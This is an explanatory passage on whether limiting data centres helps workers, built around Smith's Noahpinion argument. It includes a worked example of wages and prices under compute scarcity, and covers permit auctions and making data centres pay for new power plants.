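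In 2026, Smith presented his earlier essay on comparative advantage as an argument for restricting data centres. He writes on Noahpinion that AI threatens people economically less by taking their jobs than by using up the land and energy they need. He wants laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders supports. He mentions taxing the owners of AI as an alternative.

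A limit on data centres could help workers by leaving more power and land for households, and by keeping compute scarce so that people who compete with AI can charge more.

The opposing argument is that scarce compute also slows the fall in prices. Suppose a limit doubles the cost of a machine that does the tenant's job from $2 to $4 an hour. The most the tenant can earn rises from $320 a month to $640. If the limit also means that everything except rent becomes 80% cheaper instead of 90%, the tenant pays $180 more a month for it but is still $140 better off. If the fall is only 70%, the tenant pays $360 more and ends up $40 worse off. Someone who can't work loses in both cases, unless the limit also lowers their rent or electricity bill by enough to offset the higher prices.

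A limit would make existing data centres more valuable by protecting their owners from new competitors. The government could collect that gain by auctioning permits, as in the AI Futures Project's plan.

Electricity also differs from land because investors can produce more of it. Limits on data centres therefore make most sense while power plants and grid connections can't keep up with demand. In the longer run, a government could require data centres to pay for the new plants and power lines they need. That would protect households from higher bills without limiting total compute, although it would still make AI somewhat more expensive.

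A town can also restrict data centres on its own. This may protect its water and air but does less for its electricity bills, because a data centre built in the next county may still draw power from the same regional grid.
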